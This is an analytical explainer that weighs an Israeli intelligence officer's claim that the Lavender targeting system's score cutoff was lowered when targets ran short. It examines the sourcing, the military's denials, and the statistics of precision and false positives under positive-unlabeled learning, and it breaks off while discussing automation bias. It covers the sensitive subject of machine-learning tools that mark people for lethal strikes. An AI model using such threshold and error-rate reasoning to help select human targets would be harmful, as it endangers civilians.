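# The claim that Lavender's targeting threshold was lowered when targets ran out

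## What did the intelligence officers say about the threshold?

Officers who worked with Lavender, an Israeli military intelligence tool, say it scores people in the Gaza Strip by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military calls it a database and denies using artificial intelligence to identify militants. In April 2024 one of the officers, known publicly only as B., said that on a day without targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". If B. was right, who could be bombed on a given day depended partly on how many targets commanders wanted.

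The statement comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. +972 is an English-language magazine with a staff of Israelis and Palestinians. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers and withheld their names, identifying some by an initial and attributing many remarks only to "a source". He told The New Yorker in *Inside Israel’s Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024) that the army had drafted all six after 7 October 2023, that all had hands-on experience with programs like Lavender, and that one was more senior than the other five. That officer is presumably B., since +972 calls him "the senior source".

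On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted about 240. Before the war that followed, the Israeli army used the term "human target" only for a senior militant whom it could kill at home even with civilians present. The list had a few dozen names, and an officer had to "incriminate" each one, which meant establishing that the person belonged to the armed wing, finding the house and the phone, and knowing when the person was at home. After the attack the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank. Abraham told The New Yorker that it was unclear whether generals or politicians had made that decision.

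Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, B. said, so nobody knew who they were, and the list now had to include tens of thousands of people. To identify them, the army turned to Lavender, developed by Unit 8200, an intelligence division that The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) compares to the American NSA and the British GCHQ. For about two weeks, officers used Lavender as an auxiliary tool. Then, after staff checked a sample of its selections and reportedly found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale.

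### The score and the cutoff

The officers said that Lavender's developers trained it on information about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It identified characteristics that those people shared, looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost every person a score from 1 to 100.

The officers did not list the features. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, published under a pen name in 2021, gives some idea of what they might be: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and changing address often. The book describes a machine of this kind but does not mention Lavender.

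Someone has to choose the score at which a person becomes a potential target. The officers call this cutoff the threshold or the bar. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cutoff is 80, so everyone who scores 80 or more is marked. If it is lowered to 70, everyone who scores between 70 and 79 is marked too, even though nothing about them has changed and no new intelligence has come in.

+972 Magazine obtained footage of a lecture given at Tel Aviv University in 2023, before the war, by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, who appeared as "Colonel Yoav". He described a machine that rated Palestinians by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He added that people make the final decisions. The military had already used that machine in May 2021, whereas +972 reports that Lavender was built for the present war, so the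 two may not be the same system. The lecture makes an adjustable cutoff very believable, but it isn't evidence that anyone lowered one because targets had run out.

### B.'s words

Only B. said that the threshold was lowered when targets ran out, and the published version of his key sentence includes words that aren't his. After "targets", it has the phrase "whose feature rating was sufficient to authorize a strike" in square brackets, which mark words added by an editor or reporter. Without that phrase, B. said that in a day without targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also described constant pressure from above ("Bring us more targets") and superiors who "really shouted at us", and said that his side got through its targets very quickly.

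B. used the word "threshold", but Abraham explained which threshold he meant. This matters a little because Lavender's cutoff was not the only limit that changed. B. said elsewhere in the same article that the limit on how many civilians officers could kill in a strike on one target "went up and down", and that a low limit made it hard to attack at all. An officer speaking loosely might call a strike under a relaxed casualty limit an attack at a lower threshold.

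The bracketed reading is still more likely, because Abraham heard the whole conversation and B. explains in the article's next paragraph that a lower rating threshold made Lavender mark more people. But that sentence, the only one that mentions Lavender, its rating and the lowering together, is also a paraphrase. It describes how any score with a cutoff works and doesn't report an occasion when someone lowered the threshold.

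Local Call publishes in Hebrew, and B. presumably spoke Hebrew. If so, translators chose both "threshold" and "bar", and the difference between the English words is weak evidence of a difference in meaning.

B. also used the word "attacked", which refers to strikes, whereas the paraphrase is about marking people, a step that could in principle end with an officer rejecting the name. His use of "we" is ambiguous too. He served in a target operations room, and he could have meant that room, a larger unit, or the army as a whole. Summaries that say "the army" lowered its threshold assume the last of these.

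B. then made a second statement, which is easy to confuse with the first. He said Lavender had produced 37,000 potential human targets at its peak, but the number changed all the time because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". At times, he said, the definition was broader, "and then the machine started bringing us" police officers and civil defence workers. B. thought it was a shame to waste bombs on such people, who helped the Hamas government but posed little danger to soldiers.

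Lowering the cutoff score and widening the definition of a Hamas operative both lengthen the list. A lower cutoff accepts weaker matches to the same pattern without changing anyone's score. A wider definition changes the pattern itself, so if police officers count as Hamas operatives, a police officer can score high enough to pass even a strict cutoff. B.'s phrase about the bar could cover either change. An unnamed source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender described the second more exactly, telling +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, in the training data.

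B. said the army lowered the threshold because it was short of targets. He gave no reason for the broader definition, and he did not say that the police officers turned up on days when targets were short, or that anyone bombed them. An account in which the army ran out of militants, lowered the cutoff and so began striking police officers links two remarks that B. did not connect.

### One officer or several

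Six officers spoke to Abraham, which has made the claim about the cutoff seem better supported than it is. The article is fairly careful about who said what, and the relevant statements are sorted by speaker below.

| Statement | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Lavender played a central role in the war | All six officers |
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | Four officers |
| Commanders pressed for more targets | B., in a direct quotation; "the sources" in The Guardian |
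| On a day without targets, "we" attacked at a lower threshold | B. alone |
| The number marked depended on where the bar was set | B. alone |
| The definition of a Hamas operative was at times broader | B.; a source from the training side described loose use of the term |
| An officer added about 1,200 people to a tracking system when strikes slowed | One unnamed source, about his own actions |

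Retellings that credit the lowered cutoff to "sources" or "intelligence officers" are therefore misleading, because only one officer described it. The figure of 37,000 has better support, from four officers, though the military denied to +972 that any such kill list existed. That figure is also a peak. B. said the total changed with the cutoff, and none of the officers said what cutoff or definition produced 37,000. The Guardian gives pre-war American and Israeli estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members for Hamas's military wing. The comparison is suggestive but rough, because Lavender was also looking for members of Islamic Jihad.

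The closest support from elsewhere in the testimony is in the last row of the table. It concerns another program, "Where's Daddy?", which tracked marked people and alerted officers when they came home. A source said that whenever the pace of killing dropped, more names were added to such systems. He had once added about 1,200 "totally of my own accord", which in retrospect seemed to him a serious decision for someone at his level. This fits B.'s account of officers looking for more people to strike when strikes slowed down. But adding names to a tracking system does not change the score at which Lavender marks someone, and the source did not mention that cutoff.

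The Guardian published its own report, by Bethan McKernan and Harry Davies, on the same day. It drew on the testimony the six officers had given to Abraham, who shared it with the newspaper before publication, and was not a second investigation of their claims. The Guardian included B.'s remark about where the bar is set, which it presented as showing that the reach of Lavender's "dragnet" could be adjusted. It also mentioned the police officers and civil defence workers, and the shouting for more targets. It omitted the sentence about attacking at a lower threshold and the paraphrase about lowering the rating. Its readers may well infer that the bar was lowered because commanders wanted more targets, but only +972 reports an officer saying so.

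It is not known why The Guardian's report omits the sentence. Newspapers often cut quotations for space, and nothing in the report contradicts B. The Guardian also includes a related detail that +972 does not. Its sources said that Unit 8200 refined Lavender's algorithm and "tweaked its search parameters" during the first weeks of the war. Those changes could have included the cutoff, but they could equally have made the system stricter. The Guardian links them to the accuracy check that preceded the system's approval, not to a shortage of targets.

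The Guardian's version is also a poor guide to how many officers made a given statement, so witnesses have to be counted from +972 Magazine's version. The Guardian uses no initials. It attributes the remark that "the machine did it coldly" to one officer and a remark about spending 20 seconds on each target to "another Lavender user", but +972 attributes both to B. It also joins B.'s words about pressure to a sentence that +972 attributes to A., about an order to bomb whatever could be bombed, as if one officer had said both.

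In a later podcast interview, +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham described the cutoff as arbitrary. He said the army picked a rating and treated everyone above it as, statistically, a member of the armed groups. In his summary of the system, he described a single cutoff and did not say that it changed.

B. did not say when the threshold was lowered or give its value before or after the change, so the size of the drop is unknown. His phrase "in a day without targets" sounds like something that happened more than once, but he did not say how often it happened or how long the lower setting lasted. He named nobody who ordered or approved the change. In his account, superiors shouted for more targets, but he did not report that they told anyone how to find them. He also did not say how many people Lavender marked only because the threshold had dropped, how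 many of them the army killed, or who was in the house with them. B. may have known some details that were kept out of print. Abraham told The New Yorker that he had omitted particular incidents because they could have identified his sources, who would go to prison. He also said that Israel's military censor had to vet the article, as it must any report on intelligence matters. Israeli law forbids him to reveal what, if anything, the censor removed.

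## What happens when the cutoff is lowered?

Nobody knows the size of the drop, but a lower cutoff catches more militants and also marks more people who aren't militants. The evidence against the people it adds is usually weaker than the evidence against those already on the list. An accuracy rate that staff measured before the change can't be relied on afterwards.

### Ranking people by likeness to known militants

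A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam and emails they have marked as fine. An army looking for militants has a list of people it believes are militants, but no list of confirmed non-militants, because the rest of the population includes militants it doesn't know about. Researchers call learning from such data positive-unlabeled learning. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, although a patient without a diagnosis may still be ill.

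Human Rights Watch concluded in 2024 that the colonel's lecture at Tel Aviv University described this method, and that the tool in the lecture was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), attributes the method to Lavender without that reservation.

In the simplest version, developers train a program to distinguish the people on the list from everyone else. The program picks out features that are more common among the listed people and rates each remaining person by how many of those features they share and how strongly. Three people familiar with Lavender told The Washington Post that being named in Hamas files could raise a person's score. The scores give a ranking, and the names above the cutoff make up a new list.

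*Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (Saunders and Freitas, 2022) explains that a program trained in this way estimates the probability that a person is on the list of known cases, not the probability that the person is a case. The army wants to know the second probability. If the army knows one militant in five, and the ones it knows are a random sample of them all, someone with an 80 percent chance of being a militant has only a 16 percent chance of being a known one. Everyone's estimate is then too low by the same factor, so the ranking is still right. Developers can correct the estimates if they know what fraction of militants the list covers, but they can't learn that fraction from the data without further assumptions, because a short list could mean either that there are few militants or that the army has found few of them.

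The assumption of a random sample is doubtful in Gaza. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, so the known militants were presumably more senior than average. If so, the program partly learned what commanders look like in surveillance data, and the ranking itself could be wrong. A commander's cousin who phones him every day might score higher than a junior fighter who rarely phones anyone.

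A score of 80 need not mean an 80 percent probability. The Washington Post calls Lavender's output a "percentage score", but it would be a true probability only if about 80 of every 100 people with that score were militants, and nobody has reported testing this. The score could instead be a ranking, in which 80 means a person looks more like a militant than 80 percent of Gaza's residents. Each point on that scale would contain about 23,000 people, and a list of 37,000 would need a cutoff above 98. Even if B. had said how many points the cutoff fell, the number of people added would still be unknown.

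### Precision, and why rare membership matters

Precision is the share of the people marked who really are militants. It depends on three quantities:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Here π is the share of the population who are militants. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of militants whom the system marks, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-militants whom it marks. The system therefore marks a fraction π·TPR of the population correctly and a fraction (1 − π)·FPR wrongly. Precision is the correctly marked fraction divided by the sum of the two.

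If 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents are militants, π is about 1.3 percent and there are 2.27 million non-members. A system that wrongly marks just 1 percent of the non-members marks 22,700 of them. If it also marks 90 percent of the militants, or 27,000 people, its precision is 54 percent, meaning that nearly half of the people on its list are non-members. To reach 90 percent precision while marking the same 27,000 militants, it could wrongly mark only 3,000 people, or 0.13 percent of non-members.

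Most of the 2.27 million people are women and children. A system meant to identify fighters should seldom mark them, though one officer told +972 Magazine that Lavender marked some minors. The errors would therefore fall mainly on men, so an error rate of 1 percent across the whole population could mean several percent among adult men.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 95 percent of the 10,000 highest-scoring people are militants, 80 percent of the next 10,000, and 50 percent of the next 17,000. Suppose also that nobody removes a name after the system marks it.

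| Cutoff | People added | Militants among those added | Total marked | Precision | Wrongly marked in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 95% | 10,000 | 95% | 500 |
| Medium | 10,000 | 80% | 20,000 | 87.5% | 2,500 |
| Low | 17,000 | 50% | 37,000 | about 70% | 11,000 |

Lowering the cutoff from medium to low makes the list 85 percent longer but more than quadruples the number of people wrongly marked. Precision across the whole list falls only to about 70 percent because the average still includes the better-identified people at the top. Precision is 50 percent among the names added by the lower cutoff, so an officer who relied on the 70 percent figure would have too much confidence in them.

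The false positive rate does not reveal the problem because it still sounds very small after the cutoff is lowered. With 2.27 million non-members, it rises from 0.02 percent at the high cutoff to about 0.5 percent at the low one.

Lowering the cutoff reduces precision only if the people added include a smaller share of militants than the existing list. We would expect this if the ranking works at all. If the ranking were useless, the cutoff would make no difference to precision, but the whole list would be little better than a random selection.

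Lowering the cutoff also has a benefit from the army's point of view. If there are 30,000 militants, the list in the example includes 32 percent of them at the high cutoff and 87 percent at the low one. Saunders and Freitas describe the same trade-off in civilian uses. A laboratory choosing a few genes for expensive experiments wants high precision, while a bank looking for fraud may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a theft. Where to put the cutoff depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A commander might lower it because missing militants had become more dangerous, but the reason B. gave was a shortage of targets, which doesn't change how likely the next person in the ranking is to be a militant.

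Noah Sylvia writes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that a high threshold would reduce the risk of killing misidentified civilians and that a low one could produce an "effectively indiscriminate" campaign. In the invented list, half of the people in the last group are militants, compared with about one in 77 residents overall, so even the lowest cutoff is much more accurate than picking residents at random. But the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, as Human Rights Watch points out, and a 50% chance that someone is a militant is a poor basis for overturning that presumption.

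### What the 90 percent figure measured

The officers' only figure for Lavender's accuracy is 90 percent. Staff got it before Lavender's general approval by examining, by hand, a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected.

This was a sensible test. Bekker and Davis explain that precision can't be estimated directly from positive and unlabelled data, and Saunders and Freitas say that ideally one would check at least some of the high-scoring cases, though this is usually too expensive. The sample of 400 people was also big enough to be useful, since chance alone would normally move the result by no more than about three percentage points either way.

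The result covers only the people above the cutoff in force when staff drew the sample, and nobody has reported what that cutoff was. In the worked example, a check at the medium cutoff would find a precision of 87.5 percent, close to the reported figure. If officers then lowered the cutoff and kept quoting that result, they would be wrong by more than 17 percentage points, and by far more for the people they had just added. They would need a new sample at the new cutoff, preferably drawn from the added names, but none of the officers described one.

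A rough calculation suggests that the 90 percent figure could not have applied to Lavender's longest list, the 37,000 names it had marked at its peak. None of the officers or newspapers made this calculation, which combines numbers they reported separately. If 90 percent of the people on the list were members, it contained 33,300 members, but The Guardian puts the whole of Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 before the war. Even if Lavender had found every member of the wing, they would have made up only 68 to 81 percent of the list.

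Several explanations could reconcile the figures. Members of Islamic Jihad could make up the difference, but the list would have to include 3,300 to 8,300 of them even if Lavender missed nobody in Hamas. The pre-war estimates may have been too low, and other estimates would give a different answer. The staff who checked the sample may have counted people with looser ties to Hamas. The list may also have peaked under a lower cutoff, or a broader definition, than the one in force during the check. The calculation makes it unlikely that 90 percent of the 37,000 belonged to Hamas's military wing, though the 90 percent figure may still have been accurate when staff measured it.

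### Changing the list without moving the cutoff

The check reportedly measured "affiliation with Hamas", which could cover much more than membership of the armed wing. A hypothetical list of 700 fighters, 200 police officers and civil defence workers employed by the Hamas government, and 100 people with no connection to Hamas would be 90 percent accurate for affiliation but only 70 percent accurate for membership of the armed wing. B. took the check's result to mean that 10 percent of those listed were not in the armed wing, but if the checkers used the broader meaning, that share could have been higher.

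The definition also affects the scores. The source who had worked with Lavender's training team objected to its use of data on civil defence workers because of what the program would learn from that data. If the examples of "operatives" include people who communicate as civilians do, the program will treat some ordinary civilian habits as signs of militancy and give higher scores to other civilians who share them. More civilians will then pass the same cutoff. Raising the cutoff wouldn't reliably solve the problem, since some of those civilians may score very high.

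Human Rights Watch raises a similar concern about Israel's official definitions. In the West Bank, the military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups" and detained people merely for belonging to banned groups or identifying with them. Human Rights Watch says that using such definitions to develop Lavender would bias the results in the same direction, but it doesn't say that the developers did so.

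Some errors have little to do with the definition or the cutoff. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The data linked to that phone could be strong evidence about its previous owner, so the new user might rank near the top, where even a strict cutoff wouldn't exclude him.

### Two numbers that are not the cutoff

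An article from 2024 gives Lavender's threshold as "10 percent", but that is the reported error rate, derived from the 90 percent accuracy rate. A threshold of 10 percent would mean that the army marked anyone with at least a one-in-ten chance of being a militant, which no officer has alleged.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) makes a subtler mistake: it seems to treat Lavender's error rate as fixed. It lists a "10% identification error margin" alongside loose definitions of a target among the factors that expand the military's power to use force in Gaza, but a looser definition or a lower cutoff would change the margin. The 10 percent is also a share of the people marked, not of everyone Lavender scored. A tenth of a 37,000-name list is 3,700 people, whereas a tenth of Gaza's non-members would be 227,000.

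The civilian-casualty limit can also be confused with the cutoff. Two officers put the limit at 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant in the early weeks. B. said it was 15 at first, then dropped to five, and later rose again. The army sometimes authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander. The Washington Post reports that the researcher Steven Feldstein thought Israel had "lowered its threshold for the acceptable civilian casualty rate". Feldstein was talking about this limit, and his wording is awkward because a lower threshold here means more permitted deaths.

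Abraham and Szor (2026) explain in *‘NAZA’* that the title of their documentary is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. An officer who meant the casualty limit could have used this familiar military term, which slightly favours reading B.'s "lower threshold" as a reference to Lavender's score.

Changing the casualty limit doesn't change who is on Lavender's list, but errors in the list can lead to strikes that kill more civilians than the limit allows. The limit covers only the people around the target, who is assumed to be a militant. If Lavender has marked the wrong man, a strike within a limit of 15 can kill 16 civilians and no militants.

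## How strong is the evidence, and what does the Israeli military deny?

B.'s claim has four parts: Lavender scored people, someone chose a cutoff, targets ran short, and officers lowered the cutoff because of the shortage. People other than B. have given good evidence for the first three, but no other witness has publicly confirmed the fourth. The military denies using AI to predict who is a militant. If the denial is true, the whole claim fails, but the military has mentioned neither scores nor a cutoff in its main statements about Lavender.

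### The score and the cutoff

The best evidence that Israeli intelligence scored people is a lecture that one of its commanders, Colonel Yoav, gave at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, eight months before the war. Human Rights Watch quotes him as saying that the system was "for finding new terrorists", and he said it had helped to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads in May 2021. +972 Magazine obtained his slides, which illustrate the scoring. He was promoting the system and may have exaggerated how well it worked, but he had little reason to invent the scoring.

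It is less certain that he was talking about Lavender. +972 reports that Lavender was built for the present war, but The Washington Post dates its development to 2020. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, also describes it as a database that Israel has long maintained. If the Post and the Times are right, Lavender could have been the machine the army used in May 2021. The three people who described Lavender's score to the Post are the closest thing to independent confirmation, although some of them may also have spoken to Abraham.

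The lecture is also the best evidence that people set the threshold. In the colonel's remark about determining it, +972 added the words "at which to attack a target" in square brackets, so he didn't himself say what the threshold was for. It might have determined whom analysts investigated, not whom the air force could strike. Either way, people chose the number and could have chosen a different one. Human Rights Watch and RUSI add no independent support. Human Rights Watch says that officers set Lavender's threshold, but it relies on media reports, and RUSI only infers that the military "likely has a threshold".

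### The shortage of targets

About 48 hours into the war, Israel's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reportedly told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it hadn't struck 5,000. Halevi replied that there weren't that many approved targets, and Netanyahu told him to forget about targets and bring down buildings. This is a second-hand account of a closed meeting, which Ben Daniel (2026) takes from the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*.

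Kingsley's evidence is firmer. Eleven officers and officials said that within days the air force went through much of its "target bank", a database of hundreds of militants and locations that analysts had already vetted. Five officers said that superiors encouraged many intelligence officers to propose a certain number of targets each day. This closely matches B.'s account of the pressure on his side.

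By 10 November 2023 the army said it had struck 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel concludes that the shortage had disappeared by then. But the pace of strikes had fallen. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) cites an air force announcement of 3,600 targets struck in the first 100 hours, or about 860 a day. After that, the army needed to strike only about 370 a day to reach 15,000 by 10 November. It may have slowed down because it had used up its ready-made targets, or because it wanted to save bombs.

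Most of this evidence concerns targets of every kind, including tunnels, rocket launchers and buildings, but B. was probably talking about a shortage of people who scored high enough. The Post reported that when the target bank ran low, the army turned to the Gospel, a system that mainly suggests buildings and other sites to bomb.

A shortage of targets also gave commanders a motive for changes other than lowering the cutoff, and some of these are better documented. Two people told the Post that at the start of the war the army cut the human-derived intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. This lowered the standard of evidence without changing anyone's score or the cutoff.

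The officer who added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system "Where's Daddy?" when strikes slowed said that fairly low-ranking officers could decide whom to track. That makes B.'s account more believable, because an army that left such decisions to junior officers might also have been casual about the cutoff.

But his example might also count against B. Another source told +972 that officers copied names into the tracking system from lists that "the target system" had produced. If the 1,200 names came from those lists, Lavender had already marked them, and the officer would have found plenty of new targets without anyone lowering the cutoff.

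### Conflicts in the testimony

B. described days without targets, but C., another of the six officers Abraham interviewed, said that "the targets never end", and that if the army called off a strike there were "another 36,000 waiting".

| When | What sources say happened |
|---|---|
| First days | The air force used up much of its vetted target bank |
| First two weeks | Officers entered "several thousand" people into tracking programs, including members of Hamas's special forces and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October |
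| First week or two | The mass bombing of junior militants took place only in this period, according to E. |
| About two weeks in | The army let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale |
| A few weeks in, after ground troops entered Gaza | Officers were tracking everyone Lavender had marked, according to one unnamed source |
| From November 2023 | The army began to save ammunition and tightened some of its rules, according to Kingsley |

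If E. was right, the mass bombing of junior militants stopped just as officers got permission to rely on Lavender. They would then have had almost no time to get through a list of thousands, lower the cutoff and strike the people added by the change. E. also said that the army stopped the bombing mainly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, which would have given it less reason to look for extra targets.

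E.'s dates are probably too early, or he was describing only his own unit. The ground invasion began at the end of October, about three weeks into the war, and one source said Lavender's lists were used most widely after that. Kingsley's date for when the rules were tightened also suggests that the most permissive period lasted longer than two weeks. If so, the period was long enough to include B.'s days without targets, though it probably lasted weeks, not months.

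C.'s 36,000 waiting targets are harder to explain, but B. and C. may have meant different things by "target". Officers could not bomb a person on Lavender's list until they had found him at home and the expected number of civilian deaths was within the limit. C. could therefore have had 36,000 names waiting on a day when B. had nobody he could strike. Lowering the cutoff would have helped, because a longer list makes it more likely that somebody on it is at home. But this explanation fits B.'s sentence only loosely, because the words Abraham added to it describe people whose rating was too low, not people whom officers couldn't find.

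B. may also have been talking about an earlier period than C., and a lower cutoff could be why C. had so many names waiting. Neither officer dated his remark, so nobody can check this.

The most plausible explanation is that the two officers worked in different units. Kingsley reports that intelligence units used the automated systems differently. Three officers said that some units treated anyone listed in Lavender as a confirmed militant, while officers elsewhere said they wanted to overhear the person talking about their role in Hamas's military wing. If B.'s target room dealt with one area or one part of the list, it could have run out while the army as a whole still had tens of thousands of names. Both officers would then be right, but B.'s account would describe only one room striking people with lower scores on a slow day, rather than the army lowering Lavender's cutoff. None of the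 officers said that individual rooms could set their own cutoffs.

B.'s memory for numbers may also be unreliable. He said the civilian-casualty limit was 15 in the first week. Kingsley reports that an order of 7 October set the limit at 20 and that the army halved it for low-ranking militants from November. A., another of the six, said the limit was 20 for most of the time he served. B.'s unit may have worked to different limits, or he may have misremembered.

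### What the military says

In April 2024 the military told +972 that it does not use AI to incriminate people and that its systems are "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination". It said an intelligence analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. The passages +972 quotes do not mention scores or cutoffs.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) went further in its answer to The Guardian that month, which it published in full. It denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It also denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

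This statement doesn't mention scores or cutoffs either, but it denies them indirectly, because a score for how likely someone is to be a militant is a prediction. The denial is hard to reconcile with the colonel's lecture fourteen months earlier, in which he described a machine that did what the statement says no IDF system does. The denial is in the present tense, so the army could in theory have stopped using that machine, but the statement doesn't say so.

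Human Rights Watch sent the military detailed questions about its digital tools on 13 May 2024 and had received no answer when it published its findings in September.

The IDF (2024) gave a fuller account in an explainer published on 18 June and last updated on 19 October 2026. It calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" and says that officers may not attack a person solely because he or she is listed in it. It says an analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The explainer says the Gospel directs analysts to objects "with greater potential of a military affiliation", but it does not describe Lavender as doing anything similar with people, and it does not mention scores or cutoffs.

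A rule that analysts must check every name is compatible with any cutoff, so the IDF's account of its regulations doesn't contradict B.'s claim that officers lowered the score at which a name reached an analyst. The explainer also mostly describes what the regulations allow, while the officers described what people did. The military told The New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied only on Lavender. This claim is stronger because it is about practice, and it conflicts with the accounts of the three officers who said that a listing was enough in some units.

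### A database that ranks people

Lavender could be both a database and a ranking tool. A database can store a score beside each person's name, address and phone number, whether Lavender or another program calculates the score. Officers could then rank people by score and apply a cutoff to get a list of potential targets.

Sixteen soldiers and officials described Lavender to The New York Times much as the military does, as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses. That sounds unlike a system that scored almost everyone in Gaza, but both descriptions could be accurate if the people "listed in Lavender" were those whose scores had passed the cutoff. In that case, lowering the cutoff would have added people to the database.

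Elliott, a war crimes researcher, reconciles the accounts differently. He argues that the military correctly describes what its tools were designed to do, while the officers describe how the tools were used in a violent and hurried war. This explains the dispute over analysts' checks well, since an army can have a good procedure and ignore it. It explains the dispute over the score less well, because the two sides disagree about whether a program estimated how likely people were to be militants, and haste doesn't account for that.

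Elliott also overstates the support for the claim about the cutoff. He writes that, according to the newspapers' sources, Unit 8200 "tweaked" Lavender's search parameters to "open up the aperture". The Guardian reported the tweaking but did not say that it widened the search. In a reply below the article, a former military lawyer named Cox criticised Elliott for accepting anonymous testimony uncritically, but on this point Elliott went beyond the testimony.

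### *NAZA* and the replies to it

Abraham and Szor's documentary *NAZA*, which premiered in Venice on 10 September 2026, draws on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. There is no sign that it includes a second witness to a lowered cutoff, though one might well have appeared in it. The *Sight and Sound* review describes interviewees explaining how they select, hack, track and kill targets, but it doesn't mention a cutoff, and neither do press reports of the military's replies to specific allegations.

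One interviewee helped to develop Lavender and admits having been "uncomfortable", according to The National (2026). They might know whether the cutoff changed. Screen Daily reports that the film gives 15 percent as an acceptable error rate, compared with the 10 percent implied by the earlier accuracy check. A lower cutoff would normally produce more errors, so the higher figure could reflect one. But Screen Daily does not say that the 15 percent figure refers to Lavender, and the error rate officers were willing to accept does not show how often they were wrong.

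The film's 24 witnesses may include some of the six from 2024, so adding the two numbers would also be a mistake. Abraham and Szor say they had already published some of the testimony in their news reports, so B. himself may be in the film.

The military mainly replies that the interviewees saw too little of the targeting process. An official told i24NEWS (2026) that targeting has seven stages: intelligence analysis, verification by a second intelligence officer, operational planning, legal review, a commander's decision, a last check before the strike and a review afterwards. The official said that all the interviewees had served in the first stage, though the military had not seen the full film.

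The official also said that AI does not produce lists of targets, and that one interviewee had probably misunderstood the number of expected civilian deaths that requires approval from a higher command. The second point is about the limit on civilian casualties, not Lavender's cutoff.

By October the military was more cautious, saying that the interviewees "usually" refer only to the initial intelligence stages and in various cases speculate about the rest (Shapiro 2026, *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*). The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that the participants included people involved in operations and final authorisation. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, reports that reply but points out that the directors themselves describe most of their witnesses as intelligence officers working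 behind screens. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA's allegation of a system*, argues that all 24 witnesses could be telling the truth about what they saw without showing what the institution as a whole did.

Grobman's point is reasonable and matters for claims about why commanders approved particular strikes. It has less force against B.'s claim, because setting an intelligence tool's cutoff is intelligence work, and an intelligence officer is a suitable witness to it. He would be a weaker witness to what happened next, because a lawyer or commander might have rejected many of the people a lower cutoff added. The objection therefore casts more doubt on B.'s words "we attacked" than on "at a lower threshold". But B. had served in a target operations room, and he said the air force came at 5 a.m. to bomb the houses his side had marked.

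More witnesses may be hard to find because, as the Post notes, describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026) quotes the current chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, saying that the army would "examine and advance possible legal actions" over the film and those involved in it. The A.V. Club's *NAZA interviewees now facing prosecution from Israeli government* (2026) reported in October that the interviewees were at legal risk. An officer who could confirm B.'s account therefore has strong reasons to keep quiet, so the lack of a second witness is only weak evidence against it. The military, however, could authorise someone to say that the cutoff never moved.

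## Does a lowered threshold show automation bias or a loss of human control?

If officers lowered the cutoff to get more targets, they made that choice without prompting from Lavender, so it isn't evidence of automation bias. Officers reportedly spent seconds checking each name, which is better evidence of automation bias, though even that may show obedience more than misplaced trust. Whether the lower cutoff shows a loss of human control depends on what happened between Lavender marking a person and the air force bombing the house.

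### The case for automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. To show that Lavender's users had it, a critic needs four premises: Lavender made mistakes, officers accepted its output without properly checking it, they trusted it more than its accuracy justified, and the trust was their own rather than required by their commanders.

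The officers agree that Lavender made mistakes, and the evidence on checking comes mainly from B. He told +972 Magazine that he would "invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage", did dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He used the time to make sure the target was a man, which he said he could quickly tell from the voice. The army assumed that the armed wings had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. This check could not catch a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked.

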